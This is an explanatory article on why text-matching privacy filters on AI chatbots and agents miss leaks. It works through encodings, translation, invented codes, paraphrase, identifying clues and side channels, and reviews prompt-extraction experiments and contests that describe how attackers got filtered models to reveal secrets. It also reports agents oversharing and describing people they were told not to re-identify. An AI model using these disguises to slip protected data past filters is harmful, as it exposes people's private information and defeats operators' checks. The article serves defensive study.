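# How private data gets past output filters that match text: encoding, paraphrase and side channels

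## What a text-matching privacy filter checks

A text-matching privacy filter is a program that searches an AI system's output for private information, such as a name, a card number, a password or a passage from a confidential file, and blocks or edits any reply in which it finds some. Companies attach these filters to chatbots and other software built on large language models. They are string-level filters, meaning that they act when a string, or sequence of characters, in the output matches a listed value, a pattern or a run of protected words.

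The running example is an invented health insurer that operates a support chatbot. Its database holds a record for a customer named Joan Pell, which contains the PIN she uses to identify herself by phone, 4071, and a diagnosis, type 2 diabetes. Each is a protected value, meaning private data that a given recipient should not learn. A recipient is anyone who can observe what the system outputs and draw conclusions from it, including the person typing in the chat window, the addressee of an email the system sends, and the owner of a web server it contacts. The diagnosis is protected from a stranger who opens the chat window, but not from Pell's doctor.

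### How a model comes to hold private data

Most private data reaches a model through its context, which is all the text available to the model when it writes a reply, including instructions, retrieved documents and memories. The operator writes the instructions and sometimes includes information customers should not see, such as an internal password. When Pell asks about a claim, software fetches her record and adds it to the context. Unless someone has limited the query to the claim, the PIN and the diagnosis are added too.

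An agent, a model that uses software tools as well as writing replies, gathers far more information. It works by making tool calls, which are requests to run a program or service, such as fetching a page or sending an email. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical cycle. Software assembles a prompt from the user's request, the system's policy and earlier state. The model proposes tool calls, and the software runs them, perhaps reading an email and checking a calendar. The model then continues, with information belonging to several people in one context. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey by Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), lists six places where an agent handles private data: databases, files, searchable document collections, external tools, memory, and messages between agents. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that an operator could enforce privacy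 at the final answer when a model only answered questions, but that an agent has no such single checkpoint.

Users often do not know what an assistant has stored in its memory. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people with about 83 personal attributes each and mentioned those attributes in ordinary conversations with five commercial assistants, without ever asking them to remember anything. ChatGPT stored 80.7% of the attributes and Claude stored 31.3%. The memory page that users can inspect showed about 20% less, on average, than the assistants had kept, so a user could not use that page to list all the stored values for a filter.

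A model can also reveal private data from its training, though researchers disagree about how much. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-J-6B, an older open model, produced 374 distinct addresses from the Enron company emails in its training data when given a blank email header 5,000 times. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, suspected that many such results came from hints in the prompt, since a person's name often gives away the address. When they excluded prompts that overlapped heavily with the answer, recall fell to nearly zero across 32 languages, but their models had at most 13 billion parameters. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, also excluded Enron addresses that follow from the name by a standard template. They still found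 that DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, could reproduce 15.5% of a sample of 200, and 37.0% after further training on unrelated facts. Large models therefore seem to have memorized some addresses, at least from one public collection of emails. The context is a more pressing concern for the insurer because it contains Pell's record word for word.

### Where the filter sits

An output filter runs outside the model, after the model has written some text and before the recipient gets it. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, places its Guardrails product between the application and the model to check text going in both directions.

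In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever a reply was about to include the name "David Mayer" or one of a few other names. An article in the AI Incident Database traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, pointed out that the fault did not affect OpenAI's API, which gives developers access to the same models, so the block must have been in the ChatGPT application. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, according to another article in the AI Incident Database.

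A filter tests only the text that passes through it. AWS's Guardrails filter does not evaluate the text a model puts into a tool call, according to its user guide, *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (PII is personally identifiable information). If an agent uses a tool to save a customer's email address to a file, the address goes through unmasked.

### Four kinds of string-level filter

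A text-matching filter can find formatted identifiers with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The pattern for a US Social Security number, for example, is "three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits". Some identifiers also have a checksum, an arithmetic relation among the digits that most random numbers don't satisfy. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, the reference list for an open-source detection tool, gives both tests for payment cards, which must have 12 to 19 digits and a valid checksum.

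Pell's PIN is much harder to detect. It has no checksum and hardly any distinctive format, and four digits might equally be a year, a price or a house number. Designers therefore look at neighbouring words. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use a pattern that masks a date only when "DOB" or "Date of birth" comes before it, which leaves employment dates alone. Longer numbers can also be ambiguous without context. A test set in *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) uses the same twelve digits in two sentences, once as part of a card number and once as the number of pen strokes in an artwork.

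**Recognisers of names and places.** Names have no fixed format, so engineers train a small language model to label stretches of text as a person, a place and so on from the surrounding words. It could mask "Joan Pell" even if nobody had supplied the name in advance. OpenAI offers a recogniser called Privacy Filter, which covers eight categories, including people, addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. On a standard benchmark it found 98% of the marked items, and 94% of what it flagged was correct. A recogniser uses context, which a plain pattern mostly does not, but it still flags only stretches of text, so it has nothing to mask if a reply identifies Pell without containing a stretch it can label.

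A filter also looks only for the categories of data it has been set up to detect. Neither Privacy Filter's eight labels nor the built-in lists for Presidio and Guardrails include medical diagnoses. An insurer that used any of them with only those categories would have no rule for "type 2 diabetes".

An **exact-match filter** searches text for each protected value on a list that the operator supplies. GitHub, the code-hosting company, uses one to redact passwords and keys in the logs of automated software builds, but warns in its documentation that "this redaction is not guaranteed" because a value can change form before it reaches the log. The ChatGPT name block was apparently also this type of filter. The insurer could list "4071" and "type 2 diabetes", but the filter would then also block a reply about a bill for $4071.

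**Overlap of word sequences.** For longer passages, such as a doctor's letter in Pell's file, an operator can store every run of, say, ten consecutive words and check each ten-word run of the output against the store. A Bloom filter makes this practical. It is a compact table that never misses a stored item but occasionally flags one that was not stored. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which a defence using a Bloom filter stopped all verbatim copying of memorised text, but slightly altered requests for a change of style still extracted the information.

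Commercial products mix these methods. Purview, a data-classification service from Microsoft, combines regular expressions, Bloom filters and machine learning.

### What the filters do well

Text-matching filters add little delay. Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs on 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 private values. The designs filtered text going into a language model, but the matching works the same way on output. The design with patterns and a known-name rule took a median of 0.20 milliseconds per document and caught 88.9% of the values. All the values it missed were referees' names, which it had not been given. The three designs with a name recogniser caught every value and took 13 to 38 milliseconds, compared with about nine seconds for a typical call to the language model.

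The perfect scores should be discounted somewhat because the résumés shared one layout and drew on only five referee names. Yashwant and colleagues also counted a leak only when the original value still appeared in the text as a whole word, so their scoring would miss the same altered values that the filters miss. The experiment does show that these tools remove plain copies of ordinary identifiers quickly and with few misses.

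Lists and patterns are also easy to audit. A reviewer can read the rule, run it on a known input and work out exactly why it blocked a reply, which is much harder with a learned recogniser. Lists and patterns also catch plain copying, which does happen. If a model pastes Pell's whole record from its context into a reply, a filter that lists her PIN will catch it, even if nobody foresaw the conversation.

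### Who or what causes the leak

How far this protection goes depends on what causes the leak. Sometimes a user asks for the data. Shim and colleagues model such a user as an outside adversary who can send many messages and adapt to the answers but cannot read or alter the agent's instructions or memory. They count a paraphrase, a confirmation or denial, or even a selective edit to a document as disclosure if it reveals the private fact. Such a user can keep trying until the agent reveals the data in wording that the filter misses.

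An attacker may also stay out of the conversation and use prompt injection, hiding instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or an incoming email. The model then follows the instructions as if they came from its user. Lahjouji and Colaco call the data within the agent's reach the natural target of this attack, and agents often have wider permissions than any one task requires.

Many leaks involve no attacker. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) found that agents doing office work overshared most often in support tickets, where they wrote up everything they had seen for a colleague who needed only a status or a priority. *PiSAs* (2026) is a benchmark devoted to unintentional leaks among cooperative users. Such leaks are sometimes avoidable. *Capable but Careless* (2026) describes leaks by three agents, but Claude Opus 4.7 completed two of the same scenarios without leaking. A string-level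 filter is most useful against accidents like these, provided the agent copies the private value verbatim and the ticket passes through the filter.

Some accidental leaks leave no text for a filter to search. A side channel is anything in a system's behaviour, other than the stated content of its replies, that lets a recipient infer protected data. *AgentTell* (2026) tested web-browsing agents that picked up a secret on one site and then did a task on another. On the second site, some available actions would reveal the secret and a more general one would not. Agents revealed secrets through the actions they chose, although nobody had asked for the secret or planted any instructions. If an agent that had read Pell's record opened the grocer's page for diabetics while shopping for her, the grocer could guess her diagnosis.

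### The rule and the aim

Let S be the set of protected strings and Y the set of outputs that the system releases. The filter enforces this rule:

> For every s in S and every y in Y, s is not a substring of y.

A substring is an unbroken run of characters inside a longer text. For a pattern filter, S contains every string that fits the pattern; for an overlap filter, it contains the stored runs of words. The formula fits a recogniser more loosely, because there S depends on what the recogniser flags in each sentence. What the insurer wants is something else:

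> For every protected value v and every recipient r who has no authority to know v, r does not learn v.

The aim depends on who receives the information, which the rule ignores. If Pell has proved who she is and asks what diagnosis is on file, the correct answer breaks the rule but harms nobody. Telling a stranger that her PIN is "one less than 4072" follows the rule but defeats the aim. Noninterference, one strict version of the aim, requires that what a recipient sees would be the same whatever the protected value was.

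Someone can also learn part of a secret, and the substring rule cannot express how much they have learned. Information is measured in bits. The answer to a yes/no question with even odds conveys one bit, and picking out one of n equally likely possibilities takes log2(n) bits. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so it holds log2(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. A PIN that its owner chose holds fewer, since people favour birthdays and easy sequences. If Pell's PIN is random, a stranger who learns that it is odd has 5,000 candidates left, a gain of one bit, while one who learns that it starts with 4 has 1,000 left, a gain of about 3.3 bits.

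Bits measure how much a recipient has learned, not how much the information matters. If one customer in ten has type 2 diabetes, finding out whether Pell has it gives the recipient less than half a bit on average, and Pell may well mind that disclosure more than the release of a PIN she can change tomorrow. The bit count does show how coarse the filter's test is. If a reply gives the PIN as one away from 4072, only two candidates remain, 4071 and 4073. The reply has revealed 12.3 of the PIN's 13.3 bits, but an exact-match filter for "4071" lets it through.

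## Encoding and translation: the same data in other characters

A reversible encoding rewrites a string by a rule, and anyone who knows the rule can recover the original exactly. A common example is base64, which email programs use to send attachments. It rewrites data using 64 ordinary characters. Joan Pell's PIN, 4071, becomes NDA3MQ==. If the insurer's chatbot puts that in a reply, an exact-match filter for "4071" finds no match, and the recipient can recover the PIN with any free base64 decoder.

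Many other rules do the same job, and with each of these the recipient learns the whole PIN:

| Rule | Text the filter searches | What the recipient has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Words for digits | four zero seven one | English |
| Translation | quatre zéro sept un | French |
| Base64 | NDA3MQ== | That it is base64 |
| Add one to each digit | 5182 | The rule |

Translation also hides the diagnosis, since "diabète de type 2" does not contain "type 2 diabetes". A chatbot usually answers in the language of the question, so someone who writes in French could get past an English filter by accident. Base64 and digit shifts usually require the user, or an attacker using prompt injection, to ask for them. They also work only if the model can apply the rule and doesn't refuse.

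### How much a filter can let through

A simple count shows how much information can pass. Suppose a filter lets through N different replies whatever the protected value is, and the recipient can tell them apart. The sender and the recipient can share a numbered list of those replies, and the sender then conveys a number by choosing the reply with that number. The sender here is the model, following someone's instructions. One reply can therefore carry up to

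> log2(N) bits.

A reply can encode a random four-digit PIN if it has at least 10,000 distinguishable versions, one for each possible PIN. A polite message about a claim can easily have that many. If it has 14 places where either of two wordings would do, such as "Hello" or "Hi", it has 2^14, or 16,384, versions. Each is an ordinary message about a claim and contains nothing the filter would match.

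The figure is an upper limit and doesn't measure how likely a leak is. A chatbot that has no shared code with anyone reveals nothing by writing "Hi". But the limit applies to any filter that judges the reply, including one that checks meaning, and it falls to zero only when N is 1 and every customer gets the same answer. With two permitted replies, each reply can carry one bit, and a recipient who can keep asking can collect the rest.

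### Why adding decoders is not enough

An operator can make the filter decode base64 and search the result as well. That stops base64, but the sender can switch to another rule, such as a one-to-one substitution of digits. There are 3,628,800 such substitutions, counting the one that changes nothing. A filter that undid all of them would block all 5,040 four-digit numbers whose digits are all different, including the year 1987, because some substitution turns each of them into Pell's PIN, 4071. It would still miss the PIN written in words as "four zero seven one".

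Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, proved a general version of this result. They studied filters that judge the meaning of a model's output, which they call semantic censorship, and made these assumptions:

- The model can apply any transformation of strings that a user describes to it.
- The filter sees only the output and does not know which transformations the user can reverse.
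- If a text is forbidden, a disguised copy is forbidden too whenever the user can reverse the disguise.

Under these assumptions, the filter must either allow every output or allow none. Suppose it allows "Your claim was paid on Tuesday" and forbids "Her PIN is 4071". Some reversible rule swaps those two sentences. The model could have applied that rule, and the user might know it, so the sentence about the claim might be a disguised PIN. The filter therefore has to forbid that sentence, which contradicts the assumption that it allows it. The same reasoning works for any pair of allowed and forbidden outputs. The result holds even when outputs have a maximum length, as they do in practice.

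The theorem sets a very high standard, since a filter fails if it passes anything that could conceivably be a disguise. An insurer might be content to stop most real attempts. Real attacks are also harder than the proof suggests, because an attacker who doesn't know the PIN can't pick a rule to suit it and needs one that works for any PIN, such as base64. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that models in 2023 often made mistakes when applying complicated rules. They expected that giving a model tools for running code would prevent many of these mistakes.

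The theorem does not cover filters that read the user's messages along with the reply. For those, Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide in every case what an arbitrary program will do. A user's instructions for encoding a reply can amount to a program. Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but the long-standing difficulty of detecting malware suggests that the problem is hard in practice.

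The theorem does not apply to string-level filters, because they check only characters, but disguised values still get past them. Glukhov and colleagues describe a much stricter string rule, under which the system may send only replies from a pre-approved list. This rules out unexpected text but makes the system much less useful, and each reply from a list of N can still carry up to log2(N) bits.

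### Experiments on hidden instructions

In most of the experiments, the protected data is an operator's hidden instructions, known as the system prompt, rather than customer records. Researchers can choose these instructions themselves and then check exactly how much leaked.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever the output shared five consecutive words with the hidden prompt. On the three models they named, including GPT-4, the filter completely stopped their original attack, which asked the model to repeat the prompt. They then asked models to put a symbol between the words of the prompt or to encode it with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. They reversed these changes and counted a prompt as approximately recovered if they had at least 90% of it in the right order.

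With the filter running, Zhang and colleagues recovered about 72% of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, 35% from Vicuna-33B and 0.1% from Alpaca-7B, averaged over three collections of prompts. Without a filter, they recovered 68% of Alpaca's prompts. The filter caught Alpaca's output because the model was too weak to follow the instruction to alter the text. Llama could insert the symbols, but none of the three models could apply the cipher reliably. The filter's success depended on the model's lack of skill, and the researchers concluded that this kind of protection would weaken as models improved.

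They also tried translation on commercial products. Microsoft's Bing Chat did not reveal its instructions in English but did in Japanese, probably because a filter checked for the English text. Claude 3 Sonnet output its instructions in French. When translated back into English, the instructions closely matched a version that was already public, apart from three missing sentences and one extra. The same differences appeared in several other languages, so Anthropic may have changed the prompt in the meantime.

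Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, retested the five-word filter on newer models. They used 59 attack prompts, first as written and then with a request to answer in another language. A separate model judged whether each reply conveyed the hidden instructions. These are the average success rates on one of their two sets of instructions:

| Model | As written, no filter | As written, filter | Translated, no filter | Translated, filter |
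|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 18% | 35% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 3% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 5% | 17% | 11% |

The filter was very effective on GPT-4.1-mini, but it made only a modest difference when the attacker asked for a translation. Jawad and Brunel averaged over individual attack prompts, whereas Zhang and colleagues took their best guess after many attempts on each hidden prompt, so the drop from 72% in 2023 to 48% is not evidence of an improvement. An attacker who tried all 59 prompts would do better than the average.

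Even if an encoding would get past the filter, the model may refuse to produce it. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) used 46 sets of instructions that seven models had all protected from direct questions, and asked for them in other formats. Requests for structured file formats such as YAML often succeeded more than 90% of the time. Requests for encodings that change the characters, such as base64, succeeded less often. This helps filters a little, because YAML leaves words and numbers intact, so an exact-match filter would still find a PIN in it. However, the models were mostly small or old, and some of the failures may have occurred because they couldn't encode the text.

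One recent experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that learned from its earlier attempts. It eventually broke every defence that relied on the model's own behaviour or on screening the user's messages, in some cases after more than 200 rounds. An output filter that looked for pieces of the hidden prompt had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks.

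The experiment's scoring program searched replies for the secrets themselves, the chatbot's name, or runs of at least seven words from the prompt. This is nearly the same search that the filter performed, so a secret in base64 would have scored zero. The attacker used those scores to decide which attempts to develop, so it had no reason to pursue encodings. The experiment does show that nobody can talk a string-level filter out of its rule, which is a real advantage over a model, but it can't show that no secrets got out. Several of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, a company that sells testing for such systems.

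### Two contests with human attackers

A contest avoids this problem if attackers have to type in the secret to win, because it then doesn't matter what form the secret had in the output.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition held for a machine-learning security conference. Teams protected a six-character secret held by GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-70B. They could write instructions for the model, a filter program, and instructions for a second model that edited the replies. The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 submitted defences after checking that the chatbots were still useful, and attackers broke all 44 at least once.

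The attackers held 137,063 chats, of which 5,461 (4%) succeeded. About two-thirds of the successful chats needed only one message from the attacker, but a test with only one message per chat would miss some of the leaks. About 15% of the successful chats took four or more messages, compared with about 6% of the unsuccessful ones. This difference doesn't prove that longer conversations cause leaks, because attackers may have continued the chats that were going well.

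One of the three prize-winning defences searched for the secret in base64, base32 and hexadecimal as well as in plain text. The other two changed the capitalisation of replies, because the secret was case-sensitive. Attackers got around these defences by having the model describe each character, or by inventing a code in which repeated ordinary words stood for the characters and their case. A filter cannot come with a decoder for a code invented during the chat. All three winning teams also planted false secrets, which misled attackers until they learned to recognise them. Debenedetti and colleagues note that these defenders knew exactly which short string to protect, and expect larger bodies of data, such as customer records, to be harder to protect.

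The second contest is a public game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised version and collected about 279,000 attacks. At one level, a string check blocked any reply containing the password and any user message containing "password" or "secret". The model also had a short instruction not to reveal the password. When the chatbot was a general assistant, players got the password in 34% to 57% of attempts at this level, depending on the model.

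Three things helped the defenders:

- **A narrower job.** Players got through fewer levels when the chatbot only summarised text. With GPT-4o-mini, the average fell from 1.50 levels to 1.01.
- **Several defences together.** The researchers replayed attacks against the string check, a second model acting as a checker, and a long set of protective instructions. All three blocked only 14.5% of the attacks, so each caught some that another missed.
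- **Ending suspicious sessions.** Cutting off players after three flagged messages would have stopped 75% of the successful attacks that had slipped past the separate defences.

These measures also affected honest users. On 1,000 ordinary requests to GPT-4, the string check raised false alarms for 3.4%, compared with 0.3% for the short instruction alone. On a small set of harmless requests designed to look suspicious, the string check's rate was 26%. Pfister and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms on ordinary requests to the ban on certain words in users' messages, so the figures probably overstate how many false alarms searching replies alone would raise. Strong protective instructions had a less visible effect, making a typical GPT-4 reply about 15% shorter even when it wasn't blocked.

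### Normalising the text first

An operator can also normalise text before searching it, converting different ways of writing something into one standard form. OpenAI's *Contains PII*, the documentation for a ready-made filter, describes a version that handles full-width characters and invisible spaces. That version can also search text encoded in base64, hexadecimal or the encoding used in web addresses, but this option is off by default.

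Normalising text before matching takes little compute and catches many leaks. Most of the successful attacks on the five-word filter in 2023 depended on inserted symbols, so removing those symbols would probably have stopped them. Translating replies back into English would also catch some translated leaks. When the French version of Claude's instructions was translated back, it shared many runs of five words with the original. But this adds a translation step to every foreign-language reply, and it wouldn't catch leaks in invented codes.

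Short values cause the most false alarms. If the filter removes punctuation to catch "4-0-7-1", the date 4/07/1998 becomes 4071998, which contains Pell's PIN, 4071. Searching for every customer's PIN causes even more false alarms, because 10,000 customers with random PINs would account for about 63% of all four-digit numbers, even before any normalising. The insurer can avoid most of these by searching only for PINs in the current context. Long values are much safer to normalise, because a 16-digit card number rarely turns up by chance.

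Passwords that are ordinary words cause a similar problem. One password in the Gandalf study was IMPECCABLE, and a model used the word innocently to describe a band's musicianship. Under the strong protective instructions, 5% of GPT-4's replies to harmless requests contained the password as an ordinary word. A case-insensitive filter would block these replies, but a case-sensitive one would miss the password if it leaked in lower case.

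A filter can also look for signs of encoding without decoding anything. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a test based on tokens, the pieces into which a language model divides text. Common words usually form one or two tokens, but encoded text breaks into many short ones, so a low average number of characters per token suggests encoding. The test separated encoded from normal prompts almost perfectly. It was designed for prompts, and on replies it could raise false alarms when users have good reasons to want encoded text. For example, the harmless requests in the Gandalf study include one to convert a word to base64 and one to spell a treasure-hunt clue backwards.

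A meaning-level check can also recognise some encodings. In the Gandalf study, the checker model's instructions listed reversed text, base64, shifted letters and several other disguises, with worked examples. In the general assistant, the level with this checker still stopped only 15% of attempts with GPT-3.5, 39% with GPT-4 and 56% with GPT-4o-mini. Pfister and colleagues found that the examples helped against attacks that closely resembled them, but helped less than expected against unfamiliar ones.

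## Paraphrase and description: disclosure without the protected words

A model can disclose a fact in plain English without using any of the words on a filter's list. The insurer's chatbot has to discuss diabetes with many customers, so suppose its filter blocks a reply only if "Joan Pell" and "type 2 diabetes" both appear in it. All of these replies would pass, and each would give a stranger good reason to believe that Pell has the disease:

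- **Restating the fact:** "Joan Pell's body no longer responds properly to insulin, so her blood sugar stays too high."
- **Describing the person:** "The woman who runs the bakery on Mill Lane has type 2 diabetes."
- **Giving clues:** "We have paid Joan Pell's claims for metformin and for her yearly retinal scan."

The insurer could add more phrases for the disease to its list, which would catch some restatements. That wouldn't help with the bakery, because a recipient who knows Mill Lane can identify Pell from it. Someone who knows that doctors prescribe metformin mainly for type 2 diabetes, and that diabetes can damage the retina, can be fairly sure of the diagnosis from the clues. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that nobody can write a specification for redacting private information from free text, because whether a passage is private depends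 on its context.

### Near-copies of memorised text

The simplest restatement is a copy with a few small changes. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, studied such copies with a filter called MemFree, the Bloom-filter defence mentioned earlier. MemFree is designed to stop a model from reproducing its training data, and it acts while the model is writing, not on the finished reply. Models write one token at a time, and MemFree repeats these steps for each one:

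1. It takes the token that the model has picked, together with the nine before it.
2. It looks up this run of ten in a Bloom filter that holds ten-token runs from the training data.
3. If the run is there, it sets that token's probability to zero, and the model picks again from the other tokens.
4. If the run is not there, the token stays.

Any verbatim copy of ten or more tokens would contain a stored run. The Bloom filter never misses a stored run, so MemFree always removes the token that would complete it. In their experiments, Ippolito and colleagues stored only runs that occurred at least ten times in the training data, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. This made the filter 1.6 gigabytes instead of 40.5, but a private letter that appeared only once would have no protection.

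The researchers tested MemFree on GPT-Neo models with up to six billion parameters. They gave each model 50 tokens from a training passage and compared its next 50 with the real continuation. MemFree made the continuations much less similar to the originals, but some were still close copies. The models misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or spacing, or wrote "&" for "and", and then carried on with the passage. Changing one token in every ten is enough to keep any stored run from appearing. This can happen without a request to disguise the text or any intent to evade the filter, because when MemFree removes the most likely token, the next most likely is often a trivial variant of it. The memorised text then becomes the most likely continuation again.

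Ippolito and colleagues counted near-copies using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. They treated a continuation as memorised if it scored above 0.75, a threshold they chose by reading examples. An earlier study had counted only exact matches. When the researchers repeated it without a filter and counted near-copies too, they found up to twice as many memorised passages. They warn that the threshold probably produces errors in both directions, since a person might not regard every match as a copy and BLEU can miss a good paraphrase.

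They also found the problem in Copilot, GitHub's commercial programming assistant, which had an optional filter that blocked suggestions if about 150 characters matched public code. The filter blocked a well-known function from the video game Quake when the researchers typed the start of it. When they formatted the code as comments or gave the variables French names, Copilot continued in the same style and reproduced the rest of the function. Even without a change of style in the request, Copilot produced near-copies of widely duplicated code that differed in capitalization or spacing or contained small errors.

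Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured near-copies more precisely than earlier studies in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. For each passage, they added up the probabilities of many slightly different continuations, allowing up to five token edits in 50, and counted the passage as extractable if the total was at least one in a thousand. For OLMo 2 32B and a sample of Wikipedia, 2.57% of passages were extractable when near-copies counted, compared with 1.42% when only exact copies did. For Llama 2 and *The Great Gatsby*, the number of passages extractable only as near-copies rose from 76 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 1,606 in the 70-billion-parameter one.

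On the Enron emails, however, which are closer to the insurer's data than a novel is, larger models in the Pythia family put a greater share of the probability on the exact text rather than on variants of it. A string-level filter would then catch a greater share of what leaks.

The gap can be much wider when researchers compare meaning. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They estimated that approximate string matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of the training examples that OLMo 2 reproduced. In one case the model repeated a multiple-choice maths question but changed four of the five options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, above their threshold of 0.95, while a string comparison gave 0.699, below the usual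 threshold of 0.9.

Comparing embeddings is more sensible for a maths exercise but could be badly wrong for a PIN, because changing one digit of 4071 makes it useless to a thief while barely changing the sentence's meaning. Operators therefore have a reason to keep string matching for short values even if they add a check on meaning.

Deleting duplicates from the training data doesn't remove the problem either, because models also learn from altered copies. For *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten copies of a passage in a model's training data and measured how well they could tell that the model had memorised it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.90 for exact copies, 0.87 when they replaced four tokens, and still 0.68 when they replaced about a third. In *Hubble* (2025), models began to prefer the paraphrase they were trained on to another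 wording after as few as four repetitions.

All these counts need to be compared with results on text the model was not trained on, because a capable model can sometimes predict how an unfamiliar passage continues. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.54% of ten-token endings from Wikipedia articles in its training data, but also 1.84% of those from comparable text that was not in its training data. About a quarter of the apparent ten-token extractions were therefore false positives.

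### Identifying someone from ordinary facts

A reply can also omit the name but include enough other facts to single out one person. In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together identified 87% of the US population. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites this as the classic result in the field. Philippe Golle repeated Sweeney's calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%.

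A rough calculation shows why both figures are so high. Over 80 years there are about 29,220 possible dates of birth, or 58,440 combinations of date and sex. If a ZIP code has 10,000 residents spread evenly over those combinations, the chance that nobody else shares yours is

> (1 − 1/58,440)^9,999 ≈ 84%.

With 30,000 residents it is still about 60%. Real birth dates aren't evenly spread, but the calculation shows why the answer depends so much on where people live. A filter also can't judge each fact separately, because half the people in the ZIP code share Pell's sex but perhaps none of them share all her details.

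A model may describe someone instead of naming them because it is trying to protect them. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) gave agents anonymised interview transcripts and asked them to name the speaker, but also instructed them not to re-identify anyone. The agents withheld the name in 989 trials, but in 58% of those they still described the person with details such as occupation, institution and research area. One reply described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, named two institutions and mentioned an unusual type of lectureship. A filter that searched for the person's name would have passed this reply, but a recipient could have found the name with one web search.

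### Working out facts that nobody stated

Clues require the recipient to draw a conclusion, and language models have made that much easier. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine models to infer attributes such as location, age, income and relationship status from 520 public Reddit profiles. In their opening example, someone complains about always waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 concludes that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

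GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. The researchers had produced the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles, and they left out any they were unsure about. The score therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers on cases they could solve. Those readers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, while GPT-4 had only the comments. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 also did the work at a hundredth of the cost.

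The recipient of the reply about metformin and the retinal scan doesn't need medical knowledge, because a free chatbot can supply the conclusion. An operator assessing what a reply discloses has to assume the recipient has that kind of help.

Agents with web search can go from inferred attributes to a name. Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, then removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from summaries of their posts. An agent correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide, so the agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who are trying to stay anonymous. The researchers also tested the agent on interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted and published.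 They judged that it had identified 9 of 33 scientists, but could not be certain of those matches.

Wen and Li avoided that uncertainty by generating 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so they knew each subject's identity. The five best systems, including two whose weights anyone can download, each identified between 47% and 48% of the subjects. Three downloadable models also identified 15% to 28% without web access, using what they had learned in training, so blocking searches would not prevent all identification.

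The systems' confidence ratings were often reliable. When Wen and Li kept only the answers that a model had marked as high-confidence, six of the search systems were correct 89% to 97% of the time. Someone working through thousands of transcripts could discard the doubtful answers and act on the rest. All the subjects had published a good deal about themselves, so these rates don't apply to the population as a whole.

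### Tests on text without names

Tools that remove identifiers from documents use much the same methods as output filters, so tests of them show what a filter would leave behind. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft's Azure service, set to remove places, organisations, dates, ages and several other categories. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the easiest cases, where people had stated the attribute openly, but by less than 8 points on the hardest, where readers had to reason from hints.

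*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 anonymisers on artificial texts about people whose characteristics came from US census records. A language model tried to recover personal facts from each anonymised text. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the model found a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other facts that fewer than five people in the country would match. On average, the model re-identified 44% of people when the text gave identifiers in their usual form and 69% when it gave them in unusual forms. Most of the tools did little to reduce the risk from facts that the text only implied. The researchers chose people with distinctive combinations of facts, so these percentages are higher than they would be for a random sample.

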